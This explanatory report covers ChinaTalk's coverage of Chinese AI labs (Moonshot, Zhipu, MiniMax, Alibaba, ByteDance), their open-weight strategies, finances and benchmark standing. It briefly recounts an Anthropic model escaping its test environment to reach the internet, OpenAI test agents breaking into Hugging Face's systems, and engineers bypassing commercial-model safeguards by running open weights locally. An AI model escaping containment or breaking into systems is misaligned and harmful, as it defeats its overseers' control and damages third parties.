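# Jordan Schneider and ChinaTalk on China's AI labs beyond DeepSeek

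## What is ChinaTalk, and which Chinese labs does it follow?

ChinaTalk is a newsletter, podcast and small research group on China, technology and US-China relations. Jordan Schneider, an American analyst, founded it in 2017 and still edits it. Its subjects include the Chinese companies that build large AI models. Most Western readers know one of them, DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model drew worldwide attention in early 2025. In July 2025, ChinaTalk's *Kimi*, a profile of the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, argued that Chinese labs with founders, funding and hiring quite different from DeepSeek's could also build models that compete with the best.

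### Schneider and his staff

Schneider studied history at Yale and worked for the hedge fund Bridgewater before he moved to Beijing in 2017. He recalled in a July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, that he had applied to every fellowship he could find that would send him to Asia. Peking University's Yenching Academy gave him a free place, and he took a master's degree in economics. He started ChinaTalk during his three years in China and has lived in the United States since the pandemic.

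He also worked for Kuaishou, a short-video company that now makes the Kling video-generation models. By his own account, he was the third foreigner among about 3,000 staff, worked on Brazil without speaking Portuguese, and spent most of his time recording podcasts until his employers noticed. The job gave him an early look at a Chinese technology company but did not involve building models. He has since become an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His CNAS biography, *Jordan Schneider*, also lists work for the research firm Rhodium Group.

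ChinaTalk has grown into what Schneider calls a little think tank of "five or so researchers". Three of them, Irene Zhang, Lily Ottinger and Aqib Zakaria, do much of the research and writing on Chinese labs. Zhang was already translating Chinese coverage of the chatbot boom in February 2023, and joined full time in July 2025 after three years of working nights and weekends. Ottinger and Zakaria are staff writers. Staff sometimes disagree about the labs. In *Kimi and Xi*, a ChinaTalk staff podcast of July 2026, Zhang said the start-up Zhipu was doing fine, and Schneider answered that its shares had fallen 45 per cent in a month.

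Most information about the size of ChinaTalk's audience comes from Schneider himself. In *What is ChinaTalk?*, an older page that also seeks advertisers, he reported more than 35,000 free subscribers and claimed readers in the White House and at every relevant American agency.

### Open weights, compute and Mythos

A language model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. When a developer publishes them as *open weights*, anyone with enough computing power can run and modify the model. ChinaTalk's speakers often call this "open source", though some developers are more careful. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that Moonshot consistently uses "open weight" for its Kimi K3 model. Outsiders can use a *closed* model only through its developer's app or an API, a paid interface that sends requests to the developer's servers. *Compute* means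 the chips and data centres that a company needs to train models and run them for users.

The American developer Anthropic disclosed its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 and at first withheld it from the public because of its skill at hacking. During testing, the model had broken out of its closed environment and reached the internet, as ChinaTalk recounted in September. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software. ChinaTalk's staff use "Mythos-level" to describe a Chinese model that can hack as well as Mythos could.

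### The labs

Schneider counts 15 to 20 Chinese companies that build models. The press calls the leading start-ups the "AI tigers". The business news service Caixin Global (2025) reported that by December 2025 several of them had stopped building their own foundation models, while Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot continued.

Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked at Google Brain and Meta AI before he returned to China. Private investors own the company, and Alibaba became its biggest backer in 2024. Moonshot began with a chatbot for individuals that could read dozens of long documents at once, and in mid-2025 ChinaTalk described the company as having nothing to sell to businesses. That description is now out of date, since Cursor, an American coding start-up, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, and the chief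 executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said that using Kimi and Zhipu's models had halved the company's AI bill, according to Fortune (2026).

Moonshot kept its models closed at first, but it has published the weights of its flagship models since Kimi K2 in July 2025. It now tends to release the weights after the paid service. Kimi K3 came out in mid-July 2026, and its weights followed on 27 July. On 23 November the company put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API and promised to release the full weights later (Willison, 2026).

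Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, makes the GLM models. It grew out of Tsinghua University, counts Tencent and Meituan among its shareholders, and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its main business is installing models on customers' own machines, which made up 85 per cent of its sales, according to listing documents cited by Caixin Global (2025). Many of the buyers are public bodies or state-owned telecoms companies. Zhipu also sells access by API and publishes weights. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. Safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's engineers when they uploaded details of the attack, so they used Zhipu's published weights to run GLM-5.2 on their own hardware and examine the logs.

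MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in the same month as Zhipu. Its early investors included subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba and the game studio miHoYo. MiniMax earns most of its money from consumers, above all through Talkie (Xingye in China), an app in which people talk to AI companions. In the first nine months of 2025, Talkie and Xingye had about 20 million monthly users, and MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo, had 5.6 million. MiniMax, too, publishes its models' weights. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the five models that developers used most on the marketplace OpenRouter in mid-July 2026 were all Chinese and open, and they included a MiniMax model and a Zhipu model. By June, both companies were seeking a second listing, in mainland China, as China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) reported.

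Alibaba, the listed e-commerce and cloud group, develops the Qwen models in-house. It can make money from them by renting customers the cloud servers to run them on. Airbnb has used Qwen for customer service. Qwen became known for its open-weight models, but Alibaba has since moved towards keeping its best models closed. Alibaba is also an investor in its rivals Moonshot and MiniMax and, Schneider says, supplies Moonshot's compute.

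ByteDance, the privately held owner of TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, has the largest audience of the five. Its Doubao chatbot had 172 million monthly users in December 2025. By the following spring, the figure being cited was 345 million, a quarter of China's population. Caixin Global (2026) describes a "product-first" strategy, in which ByteDance designs products before the technology is ready and expects the models to catch up. Its cloud arm, Volcano Engine, sells the underlying models to businesses. Caixin Global (2025) put its share of China's public-cloud market for language models at 49.2 per cent in the first half of 2025. ByteDance's main models are closed. TechNode (2026) reported that it offered Doubao 2.0, released in February 2026, through the Doubao app and the Volcano Engine API. It has published weights for a much smaller model, Seed-OSS-36B, which the South China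 Morning Post described as modest in size.

The other labs include Tencent and Xiaomi, which both had models in OpenRouter's top five in July. Meituan, a food-delivery firm, also trains large models. Schneider thinks it does so "because the CEO is rich and he thinks it's cool".

### How ChinaTalk gathers its material

Much of ChinaTalk's reporting starts with translation. In March 2025 it published a long interview that Yang Zhilin had given to a Chinese technology outlet. For its profile of Moonshot that July, it translated posts by the company's engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. One engineer explained that K2 reused the design of a DeepSeek model because none of the alternatives his team had tested did better. An outsider could hardly have learned that any other way. But the engineers were writing in public about their own product, and one listed recognition among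 the reasons for releasing it openly. ChinaTalk usefully balanced their posts with Yang's remark of February 2024 that it is usually "the laggards" who publish their models.

Censorship also shapes such texts. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely shared post by a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, who likened the danger of Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to that of Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Liu broke off a passage about communism because he feared that it would not pass the censors. Supportive comments from Chinese sites show that some readers shared his anger, though people who comment on a viral post are a poor sample of a profession. ChinaTalk says that it uses language models to translate excerpts and then adjusts the wording, but that it drafts and edits its articles without them. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security",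 and in September ChinaTalk explained why it had chosen a different translation from another newsletter's.

Share prospectuses are stronger evidence, since securities law obliges a company to disclose its revenue, main customers and risks. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, of January 2026, used both companies' prospectuses to describe what they sell, who buys it and where they get their compute. The prospectuses omit some names, so ChinaTalk had to infer from a description that one of Zhipu's largest customers was a regional branch of China Telecom. But a prospectus is also a sales document. Zhipu's ranked the company second in China's market for language models in 2024, behind the partly state-owned iFlytek and just ahead of Alibaba, and left ByteDance out of the top five. That is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's share of nearly half the public-cloud market a few months later, even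 allowing for the different markets and periods. Only companies that sell shares to the public issue prospectuses, so there are none for Moonshot or ByteDance.

Interviews let the staff ask their own questions. In November 2025, Schneider and Zhang, joined by Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects, interviewed Zixuan Li, Zhipu's director of product and generative-AI strategy. According to ChinaTalk's summary, they discussed how the company trains its models and why Chinese labs seek recognition from Silicon Valley. Li had first-hand knowledge of both subjects, but he also had a product to promote.

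In the spring of 2026, Ottinger joined a group of Western writers and researchers on a tour of Chinese labs. The tour ran from 26 April to 4 May, according to Interconnected (2026), the newsletter of another participant, Kevin Xu. At Moonshot, where the conference rooms are named after American rock bands, she met many Carnegie Mellon graduates in their thirties who seemed relaxed and glad to be there. The culture struck her as "healthy and steady and sustainable" compared with what she had seen at MiniMax, and she concluded that Moonshot was in no hurry to make money. AI Under Heaven's *Moonshot, Revisited*, by another visitor, describes Moonshot's staff as the most relaxed and frank of any on the trip.

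The agreement between the two impressions is some evidence, but both come from brief visits hosted by the company. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a participant's account, warns that the group usually met only a few people at each company, who were doing their best to impress. One of the hosts told a Chinese newspaper anonymously that the exchange was a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. Such visits can show how a lab wants to appear, and sometimes how its staff talk when they relax, but they can't establish working conditions at MiniMax or how long Moonshot's investors will wait for a profit.

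The last method is the written scenario. In July 2026, days after Kimi K3 appeared, Zakaria, Ottinger and Zhang each described one way Beijing might handle a Chinese Mythos-level model. Writing a scenario requires spelling out who would have to know what, and when, but it adds no new facts about Chinese policy.

### How even is the coverage?

The main pieces on the labs, in order of date, lean clearly towards the start-ups.

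| Date | Piece | Companies at its centre |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Translations on China's "ChatGPT fever" | Baidu, Alibaba and others |
| March 2025 | Translated interview with Yang Zhilin | Moonshot |
| July 2025 | Profile after Kimi K2 | Moonshot |
| November 2025 | Interview with Zixuan Li | Zhipu |
| January 2026 | Reading of two prospectuses | Zhipu, MiniMax |
| February 2026 | Lunar New Year roundup | The industry as a whole |
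| Spring 2026 | Kevin Xu on Chinese open source | The industry as a whole |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 podcast and scenarios | Moonshot, others in passing |
| September 2026 | Chinese reactions to the Hugging Face attack | Zhipu |
| September 2026 | *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* | DeepSeek |

In the main ChinaTalk pieces selected for this report, ByteDance and Alibaba appear mostly as investors, suppliers of compute or names in a list. ChinaTalk publishes a lot, so it may have covered either company more closely elsewhere. Still, Zhang acknowledged in July 2026 that "we don't hear enough about ByteDance".

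The methods explain part of the gap. ByteDance has no prospectus and no open flagship model for its engineers to discuss in public. Insider accounts are scarce enough that another podcast, Into Asia, advertised *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, its interview with a former researcher, as a "rare insider account". There is other evidence about the company, however. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, studied 1,604 Chinese job advertisements and found signs that ByteDance was exploring alternative kinds of chip. The gap is harder to excuse for Alibaba, which publishes accounts as a listed company, has released many open models, and received the same touring group that Ottinger joined.

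The imbalance affects what a reader can conclude about Chinese AI from ChinaTalk. Moonshot is a young company that gives away its best model and lives on investors' money. A reader who generalizes from it would misunderstand ByteDance, which keeps its best models closed and already has a large business to pay for them.

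## Why do the labs give their models away, and who pays for them?

Schneider thinks Chinese labs began to publish their weights because they had no better way of finding users. He said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that openness was an "emergent strategy", which nobody planned and Xi Jinping endorsed only later. The early Chinese models were not very good, and foreigners would not have tried them if they had cost money. In July 2026 he thought this was still largely true, since buyers could get better value from American models.

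### The labs' own reasons

Yang Zhilin held a similar view in 2024, saying that the companies that published their models were usually laggards. According to ChinaTalk, he thought publishing a leading model would most likely be unreasonable and expected closed models to stay ahead because they attracted more talent and capital. Moonshot, whose models were still closed, found users by advertising. It spent more on ads in 2024 than any other Chinese AI company, and people on video sites complained about seeing them constantly.

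After DeepSeek's success, Moonshot cancelled most of its advertising in February 2025 and published Kimi K2 that July. Yang had not publicly explained his change of mind by then, but one of his engineers, Justin Wong, wrote about it at length on Zhihu. Wong thought DeepSeek had proved that a capable model was the best advertisement.

Wong gave three reasons for publishing K2. Moonshot wanted recognition, and a closed service would have attracted much less discussion. The company also wanted help with work it lacked the staff to do, and within a day of the release, outside developers had adapted K2 to Apple's MLX software and compressed it to use less memory. The third reason, which Wong called more important than the others, was that publishing the model would hold Moonshot to a stricter technical standard, because anyone with the weights can check whether it performs as promised. An outsider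 can't easily verify that this was a motive, but the wish for recognition fits what Moonshot did with its advertising budget.

Zhipu changed course in the same year. Its flagship model was still closed in 2024, Zixuan Li said in his ChinaTalk interview, which The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts* reproduces in full. Zhipu learned from DeepSeek's R1 that a company could publish a model, become famous and still earn something from its API. Li described the strategy as expanding the market first and then taking a share of it.

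Li put contributing to research at the top of his list of motives, but he went into more detail about a commercial obstacle, which is that American companies will not send their data to a Chinese API. They may, however, run a Chinese model on their own chips or rent it from an American host such as Fireworks, and either option requires access to the weights. Nathan Lambert, one of the interviewers, confirmed that he couldn't have signed up for a Chinese company's API at the American research institute where he worked, but said he used the outputs of several Chinese models in training his own.

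Fame in America also helps Zhipu sell in China. Chinese technology media follow what people such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk post about new models, and Chinese companies consider a supplier's global reputation when they buy. Schneider said he and Lambert had been surprised by how circular this was, with Chinese outlets covering the Chinese models that Americans were talking about.

Li's and Schneider's explanations lead to different forecasts. Labs that publish because their models are weak should stop once the models are good, but labs that publish because Americans distrust Chinese servers will have to continue if they want American users, however good their models get. Neither explanation accounts for the timing. Moonshot and Zhipu kept their best models closed until DeepSeek had shown how publishing could help a company, even though Chinese models were weaker in 2024 than in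 2025 and Americans were presumably just as wary of Chinese servers.

Ottinger offers a more idealistic explanation. The researchers she met in China had learned a great deal from open-source software before the AI boom and wanted to give something back. Some told her that openness was "in our blood", she said on the ChinaTalk podcast. Schneider also wrote, in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, that the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek sincerely believe in openness. But researchers who held these beliefs were presumably already at Moonshot and Zhipu when both companies kept their models closed, so the beliefs better explain why staff welcomed the move to open models than why the companies made it.

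### Who buys from Zhipu and MiniMax?

Writing for ChinaTalk, Irene Zhang used the two prospectuses to identify the labs' customers. In the first nine months of 2025, telecoms companies supplied 13.6 per cent of Zhipu's revenue from installing models on customers' own machines, and other public-sector clients supplied 29.4 per cent. Such installations made up about 85 per cent of Zhipu's sales at the time, so these two groups must have provided more than a third of its income. Zhang could not give an exact figure because Zhipu did not disclose one.

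The private customers that Zhipu named included Kingsoft Office, which makes a popular Chinese office suite; the recruitment site Zhaopin; and Mengniu, a dairy company that used a Zhipu model for an "AI nutritionist". Abroad, Zhipu earned almost 18 million yuan (about $2.6 million) from installations in Malaysia and Singapore, as part of its work on national and municipal AI platforms in South-East Asia. The same kind of work brought in only 860,000 yuan in the United States.

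MiniMax has far more users but earns very little from each. More than 212 million people used its products in the first nine months of 2025. The average customer of its companion apps, Talkie and Xingye, spent about $5 in that period, less than in 2024, as MiniMax pursued thriftier users abroad. That average must cover only paying users, because $5 from each of the apps' 20 million monthly users would have exceeded MiniMax's entire revenue for the year.

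MiniMax and Zhipu rent most of their compute. MiniMax owns no training clusters and uses cloud suppliers in China and Singapore, which it calls a "light-asset" strategy. Zhipu bought some hardware in 2022 and 2023, but by 2025 its five largest suppliers were all Chinese cloud companies. Renting spares a young company the expense of building data centres, but part of every customer's payment then goes to a cloud company that may be training a rival model.

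The market shares in Zhipu's prospectus (9.4 per cent for iFlytek, 6.6 for Zhipu and 6.4 for Alibaba) are for 2024, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Zhang's article. They predate DeepSeek's success, so they are a poor guide to the market now.

The labs' shareholders are as mixed as their customers, and include state funds, Chinese technology companies and foreign investors. Zhang called Zhipu a "state-fund darling" and found that MiniMax had sought less government money. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority put $65 million into MiniMax's listing, more than any other dollar investor, and Zhipu chose to list in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland partly to attract overseas money. Schneider's remark in July that foreign money was "basically gone" is therefore too sweeping, though it may be right about American venture capital.

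### Alibaba's several roles

Alibaba makes Qwen, sells cloud services, and is Moonshot's biggest backer and supplier of compute, so it has a stake in almost every part of this market. Some of the money it invests in Moonshot presumably comes back as rent for compute, and Alibaba also earns money whenever a customer runs a Kimi model on its cloud. Zhang thinks such circular deals are much less common in China than in the United States, because Chinese companies have less cash and Beijing watches for bubbles. Alibaba's dealings with Moonshot still look like a modest example.

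A backer like this has a lot of power over a start-up. Liang Wenfeng, who owns DeepSeek, reportedly turned down money from Alibaba to avoid diluting his control.

Free models can bring customers to Alibaba's cloud, but the company has become less open, while Moonshot and Zhipu have kept releasing open models. Li mentioned in his interview that by October 2025 Alibaba was keeping one model, Qwen 3 Max, closed to sell it. In the spring of 2026 it released its third closed model. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke, writing in the Taipei Times, thought Alibaba was looking for ways to offset its costs, and that charging for its best models would help it escape a ruinous price war. She expected Chinese labs to mix open and closed releases rather than abandon openness.

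Two other facts probably made the decision easier. Qwen already accounted for more than half of the world's downloads of open models, so Alibaba needed publicity less than the start-ups did. Alibaba can also decide who sells a closed model, while rival cloud companies can host an open Qwen model as easily as Alibaba can.

On 4 March 2026, between those two releases, Qwen's technical lead, Lin Junyang, announced on X that he was stepping down, and several colleagues reportedly resigned at about the same time, according to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026). Lin had reportedly disagreed with the company over strategy and organisation. He wanted to keep a model's initial training and later refinement together and to give the Qwen team more independence in running its infrastructure, while Alibaba's cloud division was prioritising products.

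Alibaba was already selling Qwen 3 Max as a closed model months before Lin left, so the turn to closed models did not start with his departure. Insiders also credited the open-source policy more to Zhou Jingren, the cloud division's chief technology officer, than to Lin, and Alibaba restated its commitment to that policy within days of Lin's departure.

In July, Schneider left Alibaba off his list of leading labs, saying "everyone good at Qwen quit". That is probably an exaggeration, though the team had lost important people. A former technical lead had gone to ByteDance in 2024, and the head of its coding model had joined Meta by January 2026. But Alibaba had also recruited Zhou Hao, a senior researcher from Google DeepMind, and Schneider offered no evidence about the many engineers who stayed.

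### Can a lab live on a model that others may sell?

Schneider doubts that the start-ups can keep giving their models away. Once a lab has published a model's weights, any cloud company can run it and keep what the customers pay. Li said that Chinese companies that cannot let data leave their premises usually ask for DeepSeek's model, which any contractor can install without involving DeepSeek. Zhipu's customers ask him why they should pay for its service when they could run the published version themselves. He answers that Zhipu must offer something extra, such as faster responses or built-in search. Zhipu also sells programmers a subscription, the GLM Coding Plan, so they do not have to worry about the cost of each request.

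Schneider has a further doubt, about complements, which are products that people use together. Nvidia gains when models are cheap because people who use more AI need more chips, and Alibaba can gain in the same way through its cloud. Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek have no such business, so giving their models away lowers the price of the main thing they have to sell. Schneider therefore expects them to close their best models eventually. Zhipu's prospectus gives some support for this, since it predicted that open models would drive technical innovation while closed ones would lead in commercial and enterprise use.

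Schneider himself gave most of the replies to this argument when the podcast's host, Sebastian Mallaby, asked him how such companies survive. Investors may keep funding losses in the hope of future success, as they did during Amazon's long years of losses. Training a model is expensive, but it doesn't yet cost a Chinese lab tens of billions of dollars, especially if the lab can learn from its rivals' models by distillation. The Chinese market is protected, so the labs could start to charge more there. The state might also pay if it came to believe that open models weakened America and spread Chinese influence.

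He compared the labs to OpenAI in 2021, when Altman was asked how the company would make money and said, in effect, that it would work something out. OpenAI found a business by selling access to closed models, so its example offers little reassurance to a lab that publishes its weights. On the ChinaTalk podcast, Schneider used the same comparison to warn that the fun lasts only "until you really need to have a business". Zhang described Moonshot as "kind of a purist" that had not pushed hard to sell anything.

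The protected market is worth less than it sounds. Schneider himself said that selling software in China had been very difficult, and that many Chinese users reach American models through private networks and resellers. Labs shielded from OpenAI also still have to compete with ByteDance, which Li believed dominated API sales in China.

State money is easier to document, though so far it has been only one of several sources. DeepSeek has raised about 50 billion yuan (roughly $7.5 billion). State funds, Tencent and the battery maker CATL all invested, and Liang himself put in 20 billion yuan. Zhang noted that DeepSeek could have taken far more from the state. Beijing also helps companies raise money from other investors. In June 2026 the Shanghai stock exchange clarified how "high-quality" AI companies could list there before they had much revenue, as Shen reported in *Shanghai clarifies IPO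 path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* (2026).

In July, Schneider did not believe that China had a national plan to drive down the world price of AI. He added that China could easily afford one, since it would cost far less than Xi had already spent on cars, solar panels and semiconductors.

### The finances up to December 2026

In the same month, Schneider called the revenues of companies like Zhipu and MiniMax "truly pathetic" and guessed at $150 million for the previous year. Zhipu took in 724 million yuan in 2025 and MiniMax 539 million, or about $180 million combined. His guess was reasonable for the pair, but Zhipu's business was already changing fast.

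Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan ($142 million), about five times as much as a year earlier and more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026). Its API and open platform brought in 825 million yuan of that. Installation on customers' own machines fell from 85 per cent of revenue to 14 per cent, mostly because API sales had grown so much. Zhang's description of a company that earns most of its revenue from installations was accurate in January but out of date by the end of August.

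These results weaken the claim that a lab can't make money from a model it has published. Zhipu more than doubled its average API price, and customers still bought. Demand grew so quickly after the release of GLM-5 in February that the company nearly ran out of compute and had to suspend sales of its coding subscription. One likely reason is that it's expensive for customers to run large models themselves. Zakaria said that running Kimi K3, which has more than two trillion parameters, took about a dozen specialised chips and a couple of million dollars. Most users of models this large will therefore rent access to them, and the developer can compete for that business.

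Zhipu made no gross profit on its API in mid-2025, but a year later its gross margin on the API was 25 per cent. The company still lost 2.1 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. It spent the same amount on research and development, more than twice its revenue.

In September, Zhipu announced agreements with several Chinese and foreign cloud companies to share the revenue from hosting its models, with the first income due in October. Schneider's main objection was that cloud companies kept everything customers paid, and that will no longer be true if such contracts bring in substantial sums. Zhipu also raised its target for annual recurring revenue, an estimate of a year's income from current subscriptions, from $2.4 billion to $3 billion by the end of 2026. That would be a large increase for a company that had earned $142 million in half a year.

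Investors have paid for most of this growth, and the value of their shares has swung widely. Zhipu sold its shares at HK$116.20 in January. By 22 June the company was worth more than HK$1 trillion, as Feng reported in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (2026), and four days later the shares peaked at HK$2,980. On 17 September they closed at HK$740, about 75 per cent below the peak but still more than six times the offer price, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). Zhipu kept raising money after the peak. It sold $4 billion of new shares in July and set out in September to raise about $5 billion more through shares and convertible bonds.

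MiniMax has grown quickly from a smaller base. China Daily reported that its revenue was 24 million yuan in 2023, 208 million in 2024 and 539 million in 2025. Its net loss for 2025 was 12.76 billion yuan, but most of that came from changes in the book value of financial liabilities. Excluding those changes, the company lost 1.92 billion, or about three and a half times its revenue. When China Daily asked the chief executive, Yan Junjie, about profits, he said the industry's priority was still to speed up development. Investors valued MiniMax at about HK$263.5 billion ($33.6 billion) in June.

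On 16 November, MiniMax's shares fell by more than 13 per cent and Zhipu's by more than 10, according to Eastmoney's *港股大模型概念股走低 MINIMAX跌超13%* (2026). On 25 November, Zhipu's fell by more than 10 per cent again and MiniMax's by more than 8, as Yicai reported in *港股大模型股震荡走低* (2026).

On the ChinaTalk podcast, Schneider first suggested that Moonshot was worth $75 billion and a few minutes later suggested $30 billion, perhaps because the company has no share price yet. The lower figure was right, as *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a July funding round valued the company at over $30 billion. That was about a hundred times its annual recurring revenue, which had reached $300 million in June.

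Investors were soon valuing Moonshot more highly. By September, an unfinished round valued it at $50 billion, somewhat below DeepSeek at about $74 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). An earlier round, in May, raised over $2 billion from backers including Meituan and the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile. Moonshot was also negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about a share of the revenue if they hosted Kimi.

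Moonshot filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong after replacing its overseas holding company with a Chinese one to satisfy regulators (Osawa, *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*). It also considered listing in Shanghai, partly because it needed cash and partly because so many companies were queuing in Hong Kong, according to Ruberry's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026). By October, it planned to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027, according to Kitson's *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (2026). Moonshot will then have to publish a prospectus, which Zhang said in July she was looking forward to reading.

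## How far behind the American labs are they, and how much does it matter?

Moonshot's investors are betting that it can keep up with American labs that have far more compute. Kimi K2, released on 11 July 2025, was the first strong evidence that it could.

### What K2 took from DeepSeek

K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only some of them for each token (a word or part of a word). It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which most layers contain many small sub-networks, or experts. The model selects a few experts to process each token. A developer can therefore build a much larger model without a proportional increase in the computation needed to run it.

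Moonshot based K2 on DeepSeek's V3, which has 256 experts and uses eight of them for each token, a ratio of total to active experts of 32. Moonshot kept the eight active experts but raised the total to 384, for a ratio of 48. In a post that ChinaTalk translated, Moonshot engineer Su Jianlin explained that the team had long experimented with eight experts out of only 64. After solving some infrastructure problems, the team tried higher ratios and found that they helped a great deal.

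The other changes were smaller. Moonshot compensated for the extra experts by cutting the number of attention heads, the parts of the network that relate each token to the others. It used experts in every layer except the first and kept them all in one group. Otherwise it largely followed V3, and it kept DeepSeek's method of spreading the work across many chips. Moonshot's engineers were already trying a much larger model and a different training algorithm, Muon, and did not want to add a third unknown.

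Moonshot did more of its own work on the training data. It wanted K2 to be good at using tools, such as an app for ordering food or sending a message, and it simulated almost everything involved. According to the engineer Flood Sung, a model generated hundreds of scenarios, then thousands of tools to go with them. Moonshot combined the tools in different ways to produce hundreds of thousands of agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. Simulated users with different personalities gave the agents tasks, and a simulator supplied the tools' responses. Moonshot scored each attempt against set criteria and kept the good ones as training data.

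Nathan Lambert called Moonshot's K2 the best open model available "by a clear margin", and others compared it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then about a year old. Moonshot had raised only about $1 billion by then. Irene Zhang took K2 as proof that DeepSeek was not "a wild exception to the rule", but she wrote that K2 would not exist without DeepSeek. K2's success is good evidence that Chinese labs can build quickly on each other's published work, but weaker evidence that Moonshot could have caught up alone.

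### Kimi K3 and the estimates of the lag

Kimi K3 followed a year later with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) put it three points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at about a fifth of the cost. The index, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, combines the results of several tests.

On the ChinaTalk podcast that week, Aqib Zakaria said everyone in American AI was now "a little bit afraid". He thought Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in June, and then K3, had shattered the "illusion" that American labs had been pulling further ahead in the quality and size of their models in the preceding months.

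GLM-5.2 had scored 51, ahead of MiniMax-M3 at 44 and Moonshot's own K2.6 at 43, according to *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) described it as the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark. GLM-5.2 was no larger than its predecessor, which had scored 11 points less, so Zhipu had improved without closing the gap in size.

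Schneider prefers to measure the gap in months. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, also in July, he estimated that since the launch of ChatGPT it had gone from 18 months to nine, back up to 12, and then down to perhaps six. He did not explain how he arrived at these figures. He also said the lag had been nine to 12 months only two months earlier. An estimate that can halve in two months must depend heavily on whose model came out last.

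Schneider told his colleagues that K3 was "still pre-Mythos" because it could not easily hack software that Mythos had not yet helped to repair. Anthropic had disclosed Mythos in April, so a six-month lag would have put a Chinese equivalent around October.

That forecast is now hard to check. Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. If K3.1 Pro is worse at hacking than Mythos, that may be partly because Moonshot chose to make it so.

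### The scores up to December 2026

K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 that Moonshot AI trained further, with much more compute for this later stage. Moonshot promised the full weights by 4 November in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. On release day, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis had given the model 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, and that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had ever come so close to the top.

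Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, which added two tests, upgraded three others and dropped three. Tests with private questions or answers now made up 60 per cent of the score.

| Model | Old index, October 2026 | New index, 27 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 53 | 50 |
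| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 55 | 46 |

K3.1 Pro's gap with the leader grew from three points to 12, although the model was the same. The 12-point gap is probably the better guide, because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen. The gap also varied by subject. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific research tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 34 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 63. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, K3.1 Pro beat every American model with 67 per cent, slightly more than Moonshot had reported.

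K3.1 Pro's lead in coding did not extend to FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. Opus 5.5 scored 46 per cent. The best open-weight model, from DeepSeek, scored 28 per cent, so K3.1 Pro cannot have scored higher than that.

The gap was even wider for models people could download that day. Moonshot had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best models with published weights, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 32. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 36.

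Alibaba and Zhipu both released new models in November. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and closed weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported the company's claim that the model beat both K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 at coding. But Fable 5.1 already trailed another American model in October, when it scored five points less than Opus 5.5 on the old index. In December, Alibaba published the weights of a much smaller model for people who want to run one on their own machines (TechNode, 2026, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*).

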